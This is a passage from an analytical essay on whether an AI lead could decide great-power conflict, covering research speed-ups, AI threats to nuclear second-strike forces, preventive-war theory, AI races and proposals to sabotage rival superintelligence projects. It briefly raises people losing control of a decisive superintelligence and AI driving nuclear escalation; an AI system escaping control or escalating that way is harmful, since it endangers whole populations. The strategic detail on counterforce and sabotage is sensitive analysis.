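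Part of the disagreement is about diminishing returns. Suppose each generation of AI makes research twice as fast. If each generation takes three times as much research as the last, and the first takes 12 months, the next two take 18 and 27 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as much, the first five take 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 and 3.8 months. In this second case, a follower that went through the same stages six months later would start half a generation behind and be about 1.4 generations behind when the leader finished the fifth.

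A lead in AI might still be too small to decide a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that some level of AI must dominate the level just below it. To dominate, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15, for example. They also note that diminishing returns from computing power and data make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it, although better algorithms might offset this.

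The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in Google's AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater investment in its organisation.

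Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, sounded more enthusiastic the following month. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He had also said on the company's podcast that AI agents controlled part of its computing power and used it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. But Faisal (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that Kavukcuoglu thought full self-improvement was still far away.

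These statements are compatible if AI contributes to the work without yet changing the overall rate of progress. Alternatively, Google's progress may have sped up after October. The company released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, but frequent releases are poor evidence of faster research because a company can divide the same progress into smaller releases. The October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's interview because it measured progress, while he gave an opinion.

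If AI were speeding up research across the whole field, the rate of discovery should eventually rise. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for such a rise in public records of improvements to algorithms. One record tracks how quickly people can train a small language model called nanoGPT, and another tracks the same for an image classifier. AI contributed to some of the improvements in both, but progress did not clearly accelerate in either. Discoveries of software flaws and mathematical results, however, had sped up noticeably.

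METR found this puzzling, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January 2026 that a simple model advanced the state of the art on all five optimisation problems they tried. Public records may also miss improvements that companies keep secret. The evidence from 2026 therefore gives little support to the higher values in Sytsma's range, but it does not rule them out for more capable models.

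Even a large speed-up in research would not necessarily widen the lead. A company that sells its best coding model speeds up its rivals' research as well as its own. It would have to keep a much better model for itself, or run many more copies than its rivals, to pull away. Running more copies takes more chips, so China's shortage of chips could become a bigger handicap than its models' lag of a few months.

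## Whether an advance in AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Even if a shortage of chips left China far behind the United States in AI, China would still have hundreds of nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Anyone who attacks such a state risks losing cities, however superior their army, economy or AI.

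Deterring a rival is much cheaper than keeping up with it, because the weaker state doesn't have to win a war or match its rival's technology. It only has to protect enough weapons, and enough ways to launch them, to do more damage than the rival would accept. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave Russia as an example in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can respond to pressure by raising the risk of nuclear war. The threat works less well when less is at stake. Nuclear powers still impose sanctions on one another, hack one another and arm one another's enemies.

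A lead in AI is not decisive against a nuclear power unless it removes that power's ability to retaliate. The leading state could try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons on the ground and at sea, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also try to block the orders to launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Lieber and Press (2016) write that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could disarm the other, because each had too many weapons of too many kinds for the inaccurate missiles of the time to destroy. Missiles have since become far more accurate, which has removed some of this protection, and AI might remove more.

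### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. They can stay underwater for months, they have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, and seawater blocks radar. Navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could ruin a first strike.

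AI might help find submarines by combining faint evidence from many sources. Winter-Levy mentioned sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's slight wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds satellite lasers that could detect submarines down to about 200 metres. Satellites would detect submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow each one.

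Radar can detect submarine wakes only in some conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Most underwater drones cannot operate for long and can communicate secretly only over short distances. The defender can also jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines near its own coast, where its forces can protect them. Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

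But a defender can stay behind for a long time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, writes that American dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War. This advantage did not allow the United States to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land.

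Faster research could make submarines obsolete while navies were still building them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. In their scenario, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, the science would be 50 years ahead of where people now expect it to be when that submarine retires. An enemy would still have to build the new sensors and spread them across the ocean.

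### Finding mobile launchers and destroying silos

Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath camouflage nets. AI is well suited to looking for them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could learn to recognise the trucks from pictures of military parades.

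The attacker could destroy a truck without knowing exactly where it was by bombarding the surrounding area with nuclear warheads. Suppose a truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres. If the attacker last saw the truck 30 minutes before its warheads arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of that spot, and covering the area would take at least 100 warheads. If the attacker saw it six minutes before, that radius shrinks to 6 kilometres and the minimum falls to four warheads.

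The defender can respond in ways that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. By the same geometry, a truck that drives twice as fast can reach four times the area, so the attacker needs about four times as many warheads. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, listed other simple measures, such as hanging nets over roads and building decoys. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites.

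AI may also improve deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and so help preserve deterrence. But Lieber and Press conclude in a Belfer Center brief that weapons can no longer be assumed safe just because they are hidden.

Missiles in underground silos are at known locations, so they rely on thick concrete and on the defender's ability to launch them before the attacker's warheads arrive. Pimpale expects future missiles to be accurate enough to destroy silos with small nuclear warheads. Such an attack would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to order it. He also notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, leaving the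 defender little time to launch.

### Shooting down the surviving missiles

A first strike does not have to destroy every enemy missile if the attacker can shoot down the ones that survive. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, at around 20 times the speed of sound. In that time, the attacker's missile defences have to detect the launch, predict the missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. AI could help with all of these steps, and might help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

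Cost has been a major obstacle to missile defense. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so an attacker can always add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost is engineering and administration.

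Pimpale's own figures support a smaller cost reduction. Research and administration account for roughly half of spending at one of the two rocket companies he examines and 70% at the other. If AI did all of that work for free, their products would become two to three times cheaper, and a $10 million interceptor would still cost at least $3 million. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to make manufacturing and parts much cheaper. He argues that it could, since some satellite components cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

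A state can counter missile defences with decoys, which are cheaper than interceptors, or by launching many missiles at once. It can also stage misleading missile tests so that an AI trained on them learns to recognise the wrong things. If missile defences became very good, the state could avoid them by smuggling a bomb into the enemy's country before a war, or by using a weapon like Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to travel thousands of miles. Winter-Levy said that the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

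### Disrupting command systems

An attacker might not have to find every weapon if it could stop anyone from ordering their use. The American command system includes more than 150 satellites, radars, command posts, communications networks and other components. Winter-Levy considered cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt such a system, and the hardest to assess. Even a short delay in retaliation could give an attacker more time to destroy the weapons.

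AI's ability to find software flaws is better established than its ability to find submarines. But most of the flaws it found in 2026 were in software that researchers could examine freely, whereas nuclear command systems are secret and include some equipment that isn't digital. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that states can also disconnect their most important systems from outside networks. An attacker that got malicious software inside would have to keep it hidden until the day of the attack. A defender that found it might conclude that an attack was imminent.

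*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iranian nuclear facilities and its January 2026 operation against Venezuela. These operations show that the United States combines hacking with other kinds of attack, but because neither country had nuclear weapons, they don't show that it could prevent a nuclear power from retaliating.

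Some states have also prepared for attacks on their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leadership. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

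### How many weapons would survive

Suppose the defender has 100 warheads, and the attacker destroys each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Even if the probability of destroying each warhead rises to 0.99, the chance that none survives is only about 37%.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Average survivors out of 1,000 | Chance that none of 1,000 survives |
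|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 50 | almost 0% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 37% |

A defender can therefore offset a large improvement in its rival's technology by building more weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that American intelligence agencies think China may have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

Missile defence makes the attacker's task easier. If the first strike has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, and interceptors have a 90% chance of stopping each survivor, then each warhead has a 0.5% chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through is 61%, but with 1,000 warheads it is less than 1%.

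These figures assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', but weapons that share a weakness can all be lost at once, like the drones that ran identical software. If the defender puts 20 of its 100 warheads on each of five submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine, the chance that no warhead survives is 77% instead of 0.6%. The average number of surviving warheads is still five, but either none survive or at least 20 do. Britain, which normally has only one of its four missile submarines on patrol, is more exposed to a breakthrough in submarine detection than a state that also has nuclear weapons on land.

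A failure in the command system could disable many weapons at once. Suppose the first strike again faces 100 separate warheads and has a 95% chance of destroying each, but a cyberattack also has a 50% chance of preventing all the survivors from launching. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.6% to about 50%. This is why separate communications networks and arrangements such as the British letters are valuable to a defender.

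A single failure can also ruin the attack. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of the 100 warheads, but there is a 10% chance that the defender notices the preparations and launches everything first. The attacker then has an 81% chance of escaping retaliation and a 10% chance of facing all 100 warheads.

Experts disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Many academics think that a few surviving weapons are enough, so destroying 90% of an arsenal gains the attacker little. American governments have long pursued damage limitation instead, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who thinks war is coming anyway might therefore launch a first strike that would be unthinkable in peacetime, even if it could not destroy the enemy's whole arsenal.

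### Aschenbrenner's claim and the problem of testing

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. He adds that AI might invent something new, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely.

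His main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could win without destroying every missile launcher. Although coalition aircraft made about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and related targets, a survey commissioned by the US Air Force later found no conclusive proof that they had destroyed any mobile launchers.

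Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. More than half were slow drones. Even if the 99% figure applied to nuclear missiles, three out of 300 would get through.

These examples involve old technology, so they cannot refute a claim about superintelligence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani object that nobody can test a first strike on its real target, which applies to new technology too. The leading country could test its sensors on its own submarines and its malicious software on a copy of the enemy's network. But the copy would be only as good as the country's knowledge of a very secret system, and a test on the real network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete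 certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this before launching hundreds or thousands of warheads.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon similarly concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival of comparable standing.

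The testing problem gives a cautious leader a strong reason not to attack. It is less likely to deter a leader who is reckless or fears being attacked first. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also cite American restraint when only the United States had atomic weapons, but another leader might not show the same restraint.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, agrees that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, and expects that an attack by tiny drones might leave dozens of warheads usable. He adds that a state strong enough to defeat China might still risk losing some of its own cities, and decide that victory was not worth it.

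He nevertheless estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This estimate concerns what Chinese leaders would believe, and that belief could lead them to sabotage American AI projects even if their nuclear weapons were safe.

### Two assessments from September 2026

Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, is more worried than Winter-Levy and Lalwani about whether nuclear forces can stay hidden. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he argues that AI, combined with hacked phones, cameras, drones and sensors in space, already provides a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, which he says include submarines and many missiles. He compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which learn a customer's habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

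Insurers' customers install the app themselves in return for a discount, while a nuclear force tries not to be tracked. The comparison works better for trucks than for submarines, because the crew of a mobile launcher may still carry phones or follow routines that give them away, but a submerged submarine emits very little that anyone could intercept. Bracken also thinks, much as Luttwak did, that no technological advantage lasts long.

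In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial for the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Today*, Daryl Kimball warns that AI in command systems could leave leaders less time to think and offer them poor options. Leaders under stress may also trust a confident machine over their own judgement. A state could then start a nuclear war by mistake even if its ability to retaliate were secure. Kimball proposes automatic "firebreaks" to prevent AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

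The two dangers are connected, because a state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has more reason to speed up its response. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident states are in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed.

### What very fast AI progress would change

The Soviet Union's strategic nuclear force was small and vulnerable in 1962, but Long writes that it was much harder to destroy by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had several years to make this change, whereas *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* warns that AI could advance military technology too quickly for a rival to respond. The essay asks readers to imagine that the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Each side would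 have been tempted to strike before the other could act.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could change their conclusion, which depends on whether AI improves the leader's weapons faster than the other state can adapt. They expect some protection to remain, since AI can't change the laws of physics and armed forces take time to test new technology and change their plans. But they think a very fast advance could leave a rival dangerously vulnerable for a time, and that governments should prepare for it even if they consider it unlikely.

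How much warning a defender gets would depend on the kind of advance. It could see a rival launching thousands of satellites or building thousands of interceptors, and would probably have years to respond. But it might not notice a rival using better AI to analyse existing intelligence, an improvement that Winter-Levy points out could be almost invisible from outside. A sudden advance is therefore most dangerous to mobile launchers and command networks, because better software might be enough to defeat them. It is less dangerous to submarines, unless existing sensors collect the evidence needed to find them.

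Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of a few months could be enough because the first superintelligent systems might disable an enemy's military by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small drones, before anyone had built robot factories. However, the enemy could still retaliate with submarines able to fire without orders from home.

Delaney thinks China would have both a reason and a chance to act only if progress is neither slow nor extremely fast. If it is slow, China can keep up and has less to fear, and if it is extremely fast, China may not notice in time. He thinks a change over months to years would probably give China enough warning. Bracken expects rivals to copy or counter each advance, but they would also need time to do so. Kimball expects AI that improves itself to make nuclear catastrophe more likely, whichever side is ahead.

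A defender can depend less on warning if it prepares before a breakthrough. It can spread out its warheads, build decoys and set up separate communications now, without knowing which technology will threaten them. Lalwani recommends that governments also check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. These steps may help a state survive an advance that comes too quickly for it to respond.

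## How fear of a sudden shift affects arms races and the choice of war

A state that cannot prepare in time for a rival's breakthrough can instead attack before the rival makes it. Political scientists call this preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Fear of a sudden shift can cause such a war even if the shift would never have happened.

### Why a rising state cannot buy off its rival

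War is hard to explain because it is wasteful. If two states agree about which of them would probably win, they could divide whatever they are quarrelling over to match those odds, and both would be better off without the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why they may fail to do this. First, each side has secrets about its own strength and a motive to lie about them. Second, they face a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger can promise to behave well later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

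Suppose two states compete for a province that yields 1 unit of revenue a year, and only the next two years matter. A war costs each side 0.1 in total, and the winner keeps all the remaining revenue. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most all of this year's revenue, which is 1. Next year the rising state will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, so it attacks now.

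War leaves both sides worse off than a peaceful deal could. The rising state can expect only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war, so it would prefer a deal that gave its rival 1.3 and left it with 0.7. But that deal would require it to give up 0.3 next year, when it would need to give only 0.1 to avoid war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60%, the rising state would have to offer at least 0.5 next year. Peace could then be worth as much as 1.5 to the declining state, and the two could reach a deal.

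The example assumes, as Fearon does, that the rising state makes the demands. If the declining state made them, it could keep 0.3 next year, and peace could be worth 1.3, the same as war. It would still attack if its chance of winning were going to fall to 10%.

A slow decline is less dangerous than a fast one, because the rising state has many years in which to make concessions while it is still fairly weak. The table applies the same arithmetic to a longer contest:

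| Years at stake | Declining state's chance of winning | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls from 70% to 20% next year | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Falls from 70% to 60% next year | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 11 | Falls from 70% to 60% next year | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| 11 | Falls from 70% to 60% over ten years | 7.6 | 7.8 |

In the last two rows, the declining state loses the same ten percentage points, but it attacks only if it loses them all at once.

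*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. In the paper's model, war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and both states care a great deal about the future. The declining state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d / (1 − d). If war destroys 10% of what is at stake, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a third, the fall has to exceed 50 points, and if it destroys half, no fall is large enough. An all-out preventive war against a state with a second-strike capability would probably destroy far more than half, so this reasoning counts against such a war even if the shift would be enormous, but it counts much less against smaller attacks.

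In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth "exceedingly rare". A new weapon could change the balance of power faster than growth does, so their finding is only partly reassuring about AI.

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army. They could fear it without expecting a Russian invasion, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, would have had to accept it. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Germany could not have relied on the promise. Although this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped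 at first that Russia would back down over Serbia.

A rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving up some of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack.

### War between equals, and war to stop a rival catching up

Even if both sides have the same weapon, they may fight if it strongly favours whoever attacks first. Suppose two equal states are dividing a prize worth 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and the attacker has a 65% chance of winning. Each state will attack unless it gets at least 0.55, and the prize isn't big enough to give them both that much. If the attacker's chance were 55%, each would need only 0.45, and both would accept an equal split. The symmetry argument is sound in the 65% case, since neither state gains on the other, but the two still go to war.

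Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has ever caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks that weapons favoring a first strike more often make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

The symmetry argument relies on followers catching up, but a leader that is about to lose its advantage has a reason to attack. Bas and Coe modelled a leader that has a new weapon and a follower that has some chance of getting it each year. In their model, the leader attacks only if it would lose more from the end of its monopoly than both sides together would lose from a war, and only if the monopoly is likely to end soon.

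For example, suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning while it alone has the weapon and a 60% chance once both sides have it. War would cost each side 0.05 every year afterwards, and both value each year's revenue at 90% of the previous year's. Under Bas and Coe's formula, the leader attacks if the follower's annual chance of getting the weapon is above about 8%, and otherwise waits. If war cost each side 0.15 a year or more, the leader would never attack. Faster diffusion can therefore make war more likely, although it would also leave the two sides closer to parity if they avoided war until both had the weapon.

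In practice, the follower's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances. The leader may then delay attacking until success looks close, and the follower may succeed first. Secrecy therefore helps a follower that is near success, as it may have helped the Soviet Union before 1949. But a follower making slow progress may gain from inviting inspectors, because they can show the leader that it need not attack yet.

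In Bas and Coe's model, war can also start before either side has the weapon, if one side expects to lose the race or fears a later war is coming anyway. They suggest the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours was partly such a case. Egypt knew about Israel's nuclear programme, but neither country had a nuclear weapon it could deliver. They acknowledge that the historical work supporting this reading is controversial.

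### How beliefs affect effort and caution in a race

States that fear a rival's breakthrough more often spend money than attack. In *Military Technology Races*, Koubi (1999) notes that American spending on military research doubled from $21 billion to $42 billion between 1981 and 1987, adjusted for inflation, while the whole defence budget grew by 38%. The research included the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield that Koubi thinks might have greatly reduced the value of Soviet nuclear weapons if it had worked.

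In an earlier model, Koubi's *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), countries spend most on developing a weapon when they are level in the race. The leader outspends the follower, but both spend more when the follower catches up. If qualitative races tend towards parity, as Huntington thought, they may also tend to become more intense. Koubi found that rivals can agree to limit research only early in the race, before anyone has made a major breakthrough, presumably because a leader with a breakthrough has more to give up.

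Koubi and Lalman (2007), in *Distribution of Power and Military R&D*, found that when a weapon is very important, a state does best to play down its own success and exaggerate its rivals'. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of who is winning an important arms race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues added the danger of an accident. In their model, two states race to build a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, so a state can gain speed by giving up safety. A contest success function gives each state's chance of winning, with decisiveness now referring to leads in research instead of military strength. The winner uses the technology, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

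Suppose that winning is worth 1, seeing the rival win safely is worth 0.1, and a disaster is worth 0. In the extreme case where the slightest lead wins and each state knows the other's capability, the leader has to keep cutting safety until the follower cannot overtake it by cutting more. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.9, the leader can be completely safe. The chance of a disaster is 50% if the gap is 0.45 and 90% if it is 0.09.

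The danger is greater if states believe the winner would dominate the loser. If losing safely were worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, a leader with a gap of 0.45 would choose a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of a disaster would fall from 50% to 10%.

Sharing information about capabilities has mixed effects. States that learn they are far apart relax, while states that learn they are close take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is usually safer than secrecy, except in highly decisive races. They also give an example of secrecy backfiring. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had four. The United States had built 40 by then, and had over 1,000 by 1965.

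The model assumes that every gain in safety reduces performance by an equal amount. But some safety work also makes AI more useful, for instance by making it follow instructions more reliably, so the percentages above are not forecasts. The model also leaves out negotiation and preventive attack.

In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how speed affects the race to AGI. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage answers that competition already leads companies to cut corners and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results support Kreps on openness if progress is uncertain enough for a follower to win by luck, but they support Brundage if the smallest lead settles the race.

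### Whether racing to superintelligence defeats itself

People who think superintelligence would be decisive draw opposite conclusions. One group says the United States must develop it first because it could not tolerate China having such an advantage. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

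The argument for racing works only if the symmetry argument fails, at least on the time premise, and if rivals could win the race, since otherwise there would be no hurry. It works best if rivals cannot steal the result, because stolen models would help China catch up.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, but argue that this makes racing to build it dangerous. If American leaders can see that it would be decisive, China's leaders can too, and they would have strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. If China can steal the results, it may not need to attack, but then the United States gains little by racing. China might also choose not to attack if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave the United States time for safety.

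They give two further reasons. First, a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if people lost control of it, and progress fast enough to outpace every rival would leave little time to develop safeguards. Second, even if people kept control, the few who controlled the system could overpower the rest of their country.

Katzke and Futerman agree with the symmetry argument that if AI improved military power slowly, other states could keep up and no one would need to race for dominance. They therefore present racing as pointless if the symmetry argument is right and self-defeating if it is wrong. Their argument is much stronger against a bid for domination than against ordinary military competition, because a lead could be too small for domination but large enough to win a war over Taiwan. A government could race for such a lead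 without giving its rivals as much reason to risk a nuclear war by attacking first.

They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than about 11%, so even very imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence to do so.

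This result depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival wouldn't race before choosing not to race itself. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever its rival did, making the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks that people can control superintelligence, and that rivals won't attack, will value racing alone much more than Katzke and Futerman do.

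Katzke and Futerman also think inspections would be practical, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and that would look different from those used for most civilian AI. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about inspecting AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see many secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. The two views are compatible if the last steps towards superintelligence need unusually large sites, but not if developers can spread the work over many ordinary ones, which Katzke and Futerman acknowledge is possible.

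### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect a bid for dominance to provoke an attack, but they want to use this threat to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would know that its rivals could disable the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already roughly the situation between the major powers.

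The rivals would begin by spying on the project. They could then secretly damage it, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on data centres. The builder could put its data centres underground, but this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

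They want states to make the threat less dangerous by agreeing in advance on what each step means, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They also advise against fortifying the data centres. The superpowers made a similar choice in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. In Fearon's terms, a rising state that leaves its data centres exposed is limiting its new strength so that its rival has less reason to start a war.

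The proposal relies on part of the symmetry argument. Hendrycks and colleagues think states must act before a superintelligence exists, because they do not expect rivals to match it afterwards. But they expect every major power to have a counter available in time. This satisfies the argument's premises about access and time, provided that rivals can find the project and recognise how close it is to success.

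It would be hard to decide when to attack. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, but sabotage has to come before superintelligence exists, so it relies on a forecast. If the decisive step is a better algorithm running on ordinary computers, satellites won't reveal it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that AI inspectors might one day check a site and report only whether it was keeping to the rules. The first reply is fairly convincing while companies' security is as weak as it is now, but the second depends on technology that both sides would have to trust.

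Sabotage may also only delay a rival. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack is presumably less destructive than a full war but may have to be repeated. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the delay may be temporary, since they do not want the standoff to last for decades and hope states will use the time to agree on inspections. They doubt a voluntary halt would work without the threat of force, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. Katzke and Futerman think leaders who understood the danger might need little enforcement.

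The most serious risk is that an attack on a data centre starts a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks that look like ordinary faults, which the victim may never trace. But a threat deters only if the rival knows about it, so states would have to advertise their ability to sabotage and then hide each use of it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that a state cannot easily deter attacks by threatening to retaliate if it can't tell who carried them out. The difficulty of tracing attacks makes sabotage more feasible, as Hendrycks and colleagues claim, but it also means that a state might blame a rival for an accident.

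Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may be wrong, so a state could attack a project that was never going to succeed. He describes three ways to prevent such attacks: protecting the project so that an attack would fail, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival, for instance by sharing technology. Protection conflicts with the advice to leave data centres exposed. A government has reason to follow that advice if it thinks its rivals will attack only out of fear, but to protect its data centres if it thinks they will attack whenever they can.

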